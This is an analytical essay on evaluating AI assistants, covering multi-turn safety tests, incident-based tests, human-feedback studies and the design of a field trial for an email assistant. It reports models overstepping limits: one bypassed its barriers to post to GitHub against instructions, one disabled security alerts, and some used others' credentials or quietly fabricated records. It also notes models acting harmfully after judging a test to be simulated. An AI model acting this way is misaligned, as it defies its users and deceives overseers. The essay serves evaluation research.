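Deployment Simulation regenerates one reply and stops. The user's next recorded message answered the old model's reply, so it may not make sense after the new one. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) puts much more weight on long conversations. People often get harmful information from a model by escalating gradually, so a model that answers the first message well may go wrong by the fifth, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic in which a user presents a romance scam as an effort to find a widowed relative a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless by itself, and the plan becomes clear only from the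 whole conversation.

Anthropic therefore tests models with a user simulator that reacts to each reply. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point, so longer conversations give it more chances to fail. A model that goes wrong in 1% of replies, independently each time, will fail about 10% of ten-reply conversations. A tester who compares one model's failure rate per reply with another's per conversation could mistake this difference in counting for a difference between the models.

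A replay can start in the middle of a long conversation, but the earlier replies come from the old model. Suppose the old model answered the first four questions about the widow without objecting. The new model might have objected at the second, in which case the replay tests it at a point it would never have reached and exaggerates the risk. If the old model had instead objected early and the user had given up, the test would understate the risk, because the record would contain no fifth question.

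Testing one reply may be enough to estimate how often ordinary faults occur, because most users are not trying to manipulate the model. A simulated conversation is better for finding out whether a determined person can cause a particular fault, but the fault rate it produces is hard to interpret because the user is invented. Anthropic advises testers to say how simulated users may differ from real ones and to check them against real use where possible.

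Anthropic also warns against using refusals as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who need help. Anthropic recommends measuring harmful compliance and needless refusal separately. The same applies to value learning, because an email assistant that asks for confirmation before every message will never send the wrong one, but its user will soon stop using it.

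### Tests made from incidents

A developer can also build tests from past failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI let its staff use under supervision. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The rules of the public benchmark it was working on required participants to submit results to GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the barriers around it and then submitted its results to GitHub.

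Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers, so a short test would not have revealed the problem. Part of the problem is that the model failed to work out what the user wanted, because her instruction should have taken priority over the benchmark's rules. In another case, described in OpenAI's December post, an agent was told not to send Slack messages and interpreted this so broadly that it switched off security alerts. Both instructions look clear enough to a person, and a tester might not have anticipated either misreading.

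OpenAI withdrew the long-running model, turned the incidents into tests, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. It reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But it published no figures for this, and it had also added a monitoring system and given users more control, so it is unclear how much the tests contributed.

OpenAI also replayed a small set of the original situations to check the new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. In a footnote, the company cautions that a model may not repeat the same misconduct in a replay, because its behaviour varies by chance and the reconstruction is imperfect. The fault may therefore still be present even if the misconduct does not recur in a replay.

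Anthropic tested two newer models in a recreation of a cybersecurity incident involving its Claude Mythos 5 model. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. Each time they took a harmful action, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. They might have been more careful if they had thought it was real, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside the test.

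Tests built from real conversations represent past use realistically, but they include only failures that someone noticed. A team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes them may fix those cases without fixing the cause. Testing the model on new situations with the same underlying conflict, such as one between a user's instruction and a website's rules, would show whether it had learned more than how to handle the original cases.

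### Putting the evidence together

In its December post, OpenAI explains why it uses several kinds of test. Fixed tests are good for comparing models and noticing when an old problem returns. Monitoring and replays cover a wider range of real work. To find failures too rare to appear there, OpenAI gives other AI agents a lot of computing power and has them search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a job, and models that made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Because the agents search for failures deliberately, their results can show that a failure is possible but not how often users will meet it. OpenAI turns some of the findings into fixed tests.

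Several kinds of evidence are more convincing than one only if they can fail independently. OpenAI's fixed tests, replays and monitoring all rely on language models to recognise misconduct. Anthropic notes that such graders can miss harmful information, for instance when a reply also includes a warning, and that they may give higher ratings to long answers or to models from their own company. In Deployment Simulation, the same grader was used to calculate both the forecast and the real rate. If it misses half of all invented facts in both, the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, but people would need to check a sample from the study to know how large this error was.

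The study also comes from the company whose models it tested, and outsiders cannot repeat it on the same private conversations. Some outside scrutiny is planned. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for staff of Transluce, a research organisation, to spend six weeks inside the company examining how well its alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work there for four months and may publicly explain what limits they worked under.

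For value learning, Deployment Simulation's most serious gap is that it does not measure whether users got what they wanted. Its categories include a few faults that affect this, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. But an email assistant's most common failure may be an honest, harmless draft that the user dislikes, and none of the 20 categories would count it. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o showed that a release can pass a company's tests and still have a fault that none of them measures. A language model could grade how well the new drafts suit the user, but it would have to guess her taste, because she has never seen them and the old conversation records at most her opinion of the old draft.

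## What would a realistic test with real people look like?

A user who takes part in a test can say for herself whether a draft suits her. A realistic test would put the assistant in people's own inboxes and run long enough for them to see what results its emails have.

Suppose researchers want to test an office assistant that learns how its users like to handle email. They recruit office workers and follow them for three months. The assistant drafts replies and suggests which messages to answer first. The user sends, edits or discards each draft, and the assistant learns from these choices. Earlier studies have used parts of this design with Minecraft players, a food charity and users of a social network.

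### Judging without a right answer

There is no reward function for a tactful email, so people have to judge the results. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest designed around this problem. Teams built agents for the video game Minecraft and received a written description of each task but no reward function. The four tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up a pair of animals, and build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

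The organisers chose an open-ended game because simpler environments can reveal the goal. They cite an experiment in which a simulated one-legged robot received the same reward at every step and still reached about a third of expert performance, because staying upright was most of the task.

Contractors watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the one that had done better. A rating system similar to those for chess players turned thousands of these choices into scores. To combine the four tasks, the organisers converted each score x to

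$$\frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\,1)}$$

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of all the agents' scores on that task. The minimum of 1 in the denominator stops tiny differences from deciding the contest when all the agents perform about equally. This happened with the house, on which nobody made much progress.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that about 300 people registered and ten teams entered all four tasks. The top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth scored 0.05. The organisers think a second round of judging could have reordered the top three. The winners came first because they scored 2.81 on the waterfall task. Their average on the other three tasks was slightly below zero, so their overall score is a poor guide to how well their agent would build a house.

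The contest allowed any method, which makes it weak evidence about value learning. The winning team wrote parts of its agent's behaviour by hand, and none of the top teams used the live human feedback that the rules allowed. The third-placed team trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but it did not visibly improve the agent. However, the labels came from simple rules, such as always preferring a person's clip to an agent's, so a reward model trained on real human judgements might not fail in the same way.

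The email trial can use human judgments instead of a reward function, as BASALT does, but it needs different questions. BASALT's scores rank agents against each other but do not show whether any of them is good enough to use. The contractors who judged the agents also had no use for the results, such as a cave or a waterfall. The person who has to send each email should judge it, saying both whether it is good enough and whether it is better than another draft.

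### Who takes part, and what is at stake

The researchers should recruit people like those who will use the assistant. They might approach forty organisations, such as clinics, law firms and council offices, and make sure to include older workers, people writing in a second language and people who dislike AI. An average over a narrow sample could hide differences like the dialect gap that Seshadri and colleagues found.

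The software should also pick a few emails at random each week and ask participants about those. If participants choose which emails to discuss, they will probably remember the embarrassing ones.

The stakes come from the participants' own work, since a clumsy reply may lose them a client's goodwill. The researchers should pay people for answering questions, and pay them the same if they stop using the assistant. Otherwise some will keep using a tool they dislike just to get paid.

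### What to compare the assistant with

Participants may be happy with their email after three months simply because the language model writes well. The researchers therefore need a comparison group whose assistant has the same language model, interface and tools but doesn't learn from behaviour. Participants in this group write a paragraph of instructions on the first day and can change it whenever they like. This is a demanding comparison, but a company has little reason to infer people's wishes from their behaviour if it can get equally good results by asking.

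Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, show how to place an assistant between a lower and an upper reference point. They tested an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. The person could see a blueprint of the house, but the assistant had to work out the plan, one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possibilities, from what she built. It predicted the finished house and her next moves, then searched for actions that would help.

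Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. The order varied between participants because people get faster with practice. Nobody knew which assistant they had.

Participants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. The new assistant had also done better than the imitator in simulation, where a simulated builder took 179 actions on average with the new assistant, 241 with the imitator and 245 alone.

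The simulation probably predicted the ranking because the researchers had fitted the simulated builder to recordings of five real people. The researchers also tried simulated builders that maximised the reward, which finished 96% or 97% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people and 44% for the fitted builder. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising builders did worst when paired with other simulated builders.

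In the human study, the researchers assigned each house and displayed it on the screen, so there was a right answer. Participants didn't have to discover what they wanted, and they didn't change their minds. The result is good evidence that people found the assistant helpful in working towards a fixed goal, but much weaker evidence that it could learn someone's taste in houses.

Unlike the builders, email users cannot try every version, because what the assistant and user learn about each other over three months cannot be erased between rounds. The trial therefore has to assign people to groups at random. A small extra group could work with a human secretary to indicate roughly how much improvement is possible.

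### When preferences conflict or change

In many offices, people who share an inbox disagree. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) dealt with a similar conflict at 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that need it. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving, but may leave poorer or more distant ones with less. Over a year, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of their own views. For each donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives each recipient points for its place in each ranking.

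For example, suppose five colleagues share an inbox and the assistant has three drafts for them to rank. Under this rule, a draft earns 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third place.

| Draft | Three colleagues rank it | Two colleagues rank it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1st | 3rd | 6 |
| Short but polite | 2nd | 1st | 7 |
| Formal | 3rd | 2nd | 2 |

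The polite draft wins, although a majority would have chosen the blunt one. Either result is defensible, so the researchers have to choose a rule before the trial. They also have to report how satisfied the outvoted people are, because an average over the whole office could hide one colleague who hates every email.

When the WeBuildAI researchers tested their algorithm on records of past donations, it distributed food more equally than human dispatchers had, without hurting efficiency. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the result. But a test on past records cannot measure how volunteers would respond to longer drives, and people may trust an algorithm partly because they helped to make it. The researchers also found that how they helped participants build the models may have influenced the beliefs they recorded.

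Preferences can also change over three months. The researchers can ask each participant to choose between the same 20 pairs of drafts at the start, middle and end. A few reversals would mean little, as the kidney study showed. But if someone picks the formal draft in 18 pairs in the first week and only 5 in the last, her taste has probably changed. The researchers can then check how quickly the assistant detected the change.

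The assistant may have caused the change. If both groups come to prefer shorter emails, the cause is probably something they share, such as a busy season. If only the group with the learning assistant does, the assistant may have led its users to prefer what it writes. A high approval rating at the end would then overstate how well it had learned their original preferences.

### What to measure, and when

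The main measure could be the share of emails needing a reply that the assistant handles successfully. It succeeds if the user sends its draft with little editing and a week later is still glad to have sent it. Discarded drafts count as failures. Emails the assistant did not attempt also count as failures, because otherwise it could raise its score by drafting only easy replies.

During the three months, the software can also record how long users spend on email, how much they edit and how often the assistant asks them a question. At the end, each participant chooses between keeping the assistant for another three months and taking $20. Unlike a rating, this choice requires giving something up. A last questionnaire three months later can show whether those who kept the assistant are still content.

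A trial can also look for effects that users would not mention when judging how well a service works. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension rearranged participants' real feeds to show either fewer or more posts that a language model had identified as expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents. This changed participants' feelings about the opposing party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale.

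The experiment showed that outsiders can change a real product and measure the consequences without the company's help. It gives stronger causal evidence than the study of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, who only simulated their alternative feed. But ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts. The researchers also decided which posts to move, so they tested how a particular ranking affects people, not whether a system can learn what people want. An email trial could likewise measure whether participants get on better or worse with their colleagues.

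### How many people are needed?

Suppose the assistant with written instructions succeeds with 80% of emails. The researchers want to notice if the learning assistant manages only 74%. If they take one random email from each person, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.74. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The formula gives about 770 people per group, or roughly 800 with a small allowance for dropouts. If a fifth of the participants drop out, each group needs to start with about 960. Detecting a fall of only three points takes about 2,900 people per group.

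Asking about several emails from each person reduces these numbers, though less than one might expect, because a user who dislikes one draft is likelier to dislike the next. With m emails per person and a correlation of ρ between two emails from the same person, the study needs

$$n \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

people in each group. With 50 emails each, this is about 90 people if ρ is 0.1 and about 240 if ρ is 0.3. The researchers can estimate ρ from a small pilot. They may still want the larger sample, because 90 people are too few to compare age groups or to find a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

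Sixteen people were enough for Laidlaw and colleagues because the differences were large and each person tried every assistant. They paid each participant $20, or $320 in all. Paying 1,600 email users $20 an hour to spend six hours each answering questions would cost $192,000, not including software or staff.

### Consent, harm and privacy

The people who write to participants have not agreed to take part in the study. A patient who emails a clinic, for example, does not expect researchers to read her message. The assistant should therefore run inside each organisation's own systems and send the researchers only ratings, counts and lengths of edits. Users should be able to exclude any conversation. These rules protect people but limit the evidence, because the researchers cannot read the emails the assistant handled badly unless everyone involved agrees.

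Each email could end with a notice about the assistant, but recipients might then reply differently, which would change what the trial measures. Telling an organisation's regular contacts beforehand seems a reasonable compromise.

Employees may also feel unable to refuse if their manager is enthusiastic about the study. The researchers should recruit them privately and never tell the employer who declined, who dropped out or what scores anyone's emails received.

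A live trial can harm people in ways a simulation cannot. The feed experiment deliberately showed some participants more hostile posts, though only for ten days. An email trial doesn't need to make anyone's assistant worse on purpose, but an assistant might get worse as it learns. The user should approve every message before it goes out, and the assistant should not handle messages about dismissals, medical results or legal threats. An independent panel should be able to stop the trial if serious complaints pass a limit set in advance. Because of these precautions, the results will not apply to an assistant that sends email unsupervised.

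### Weaker control over causes

Researchers control much less in an office than in a laboratory. Colleagues in different groups may share tips or copy each other's instructions, which would make the two assistants look more alike than they are. Assigning everyone in an office to the same group prevents this, but the test then needs more people, because colleagues' results resemble each other, as one person's emails do.

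Dropout can distort the result more seriously. Suppose 100 people start and 25 give up because they dislike the assistant. If 64 of the remaining 75 are satisfied, counting only those who finished gives 85% satisfaction, although only 64% of those who started were satisfied. Researchers should include everyone they assigned and try to interview those who left.

The language model has to stay the same for three months, or an update could cause a change that looks like learning. If the company must replace the model, the researchers should switch both groups on the same day and analyse the periods before and after the switch separately. The switch would also serve as a retraining test, since the assistant would have to apply what it had learned about each user through a new model.

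### From toy test to field trial

Nobody should begin with 1,600 people. Cheaper tests can find many faults first, and each supports a different claim.

| Test | In the email example | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic toy test | A programmed user with three known rules | The method does, or does not, have a particular fault |
| Human study | Fifty people judge drafts for an afternoon | People can teach the assistant, and it beats certain rivals on these tasks |
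| Limited release | Sixty volunteers use it on their own email for a month | Serious problems are not very common among users like these |
| Field trial | Two random groups use different assistants for three months | Learning helps or harms users like these, by roughly this much |

A limited release has no comparison group, so it cannot show that learning helped, but it can put an upper limit on the rate of serious problems. If none of the sixty volunteers has one, the true rate among similar people is probably below 5%. That limit would be reassuring for spelling mistakes but not for leaked secrets. Before the release, a developer that already has users can also replay their old requests, as in Deployment Simulation.

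A serious failure at an early stage is usually a good reason to stop and repair the system, but a success only justifies moving on to the next test.

The researchers should also put the field trial's participants through the afternoon study first and record its prediction for each assistant. If the prediction is 80% and the trial result is 74%, they have measured the gap for this kind of assistant and can allow for it next time. They will also find out whether the people who seemed easy to please in the afternoon study were easy to please at work.

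### Naming the level of the evidence

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, want every claim that a system is aligned to name the level of its evidence. They distinguish four levels: the model's training, single responses, whole interactions, and deployment in an organisation with its own rules and supervision. They write deployed behaviour as

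$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

M is the model. S is everything built around it, such as its instructions, memory and interface. C is the context, including who uses it and who supervises it. For example, two clinics might use the same model, while only one requires it to ask about allergies before giving advice. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both clinics, although their patients would receive different answers.

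To test how much S matters, they gave three language models 15 questions about medicine, law and technology. Each model answered every question under four sets of instructions, which made 180 transcripts. Two coders who did not know which instructions the model had received scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on several qualities, including whether the answer helped the user to check it, for instance by stating its assumptions.

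Twelve of the questions left out information that the model needed. On these, instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with or without these instructions. Llama 4 Scout's average fell from 1.25 to 0.50, but its scores did not differ significantly across the four sets of instructions.

This is decent evidence that the same instructions can affect models differently, so a company cannot assume a safeguard that works with one model will work with its replacement. But the test was small, with twelve transcripts behind each average. No users took part, so a high score means that an answer looked easy to check, not that anyone checked it or made a better decision. By the paper's own standard, the experiment supports only modest claims about deployment.

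Vishwarupe and colleagues go too far when they treat evidence from one level as an upper bound for the levels above it, because tests can also make a system look worse than it is, as happened in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

The recommendation to name the level still holds despite this objection. The paper provides a short form on which researchers report the level of their claim, the evidence at each level, the set-up, the users and the limits of the claim. They can answer "not measured" where necessary. For the email trial, the claim "the assistant is aligned with its users" would become "this model, with this memory and interface, wrote emails that 80% of office staff in these organisations approved of a week later, when they checked every draft".

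### Are field trials too slow?

A three-month trial can easily take most of a year once researchers have recruited people and analysed the results. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months. By the time the analysis is finished, OpenAI may have stopped offering the model the researchers tested.

Vishwarupe and colleagues consider a related objection, that only tests of models and single responses are cheap and standard enough to compare systems across laboratories. They reply that researchers should standardise the instructions and interface so that tests of whole interactions become comparable too. This would help with comparisons, but it wouldn't shorten a three-month test.

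A large company can give a new version to 1,600 users in a day. The test takes longer because some outcomes take time to appear, and OpenAI's quick comparisons of the sycophantic GPT-4o missed these. Vishwarupe and colleagues also warn that clicks and retention measure whether a product meets the company's goals, which may differ from its users' goals.

In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argue that companies should test each product's workflow with data from its own users, before and after release. That would be faster than running a separate trial for every model. They run organisations that provide such evaluations, so they have a stake in the advice, and they support it with examples rather than a comparison of testing methods.

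The objection is strongest when a company has to decide whether to release a particular version next week. A field trial would take too long, so the company has to rely on quicker tests and a limited release. The objection is weaker for questions about people, such as how often users change their minds and how well a quick rating predicts what they think a week later. The answers probably depend less on the version of the model, so they could remain useful after that version is retired.

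A company could therefore keep a permanent panel of volunteers and give each new version to a random part of it. The company would test most versions for two weeks, long enough to collect the week-later judgements. It would run the full three-month test when it changed how the assistant learns, or when the two-week results stopped agreeing with its laboratory tests. Two weeks would be too short to find out whether users had come to depend on the assistant or whether their tastes had shifted to match it.
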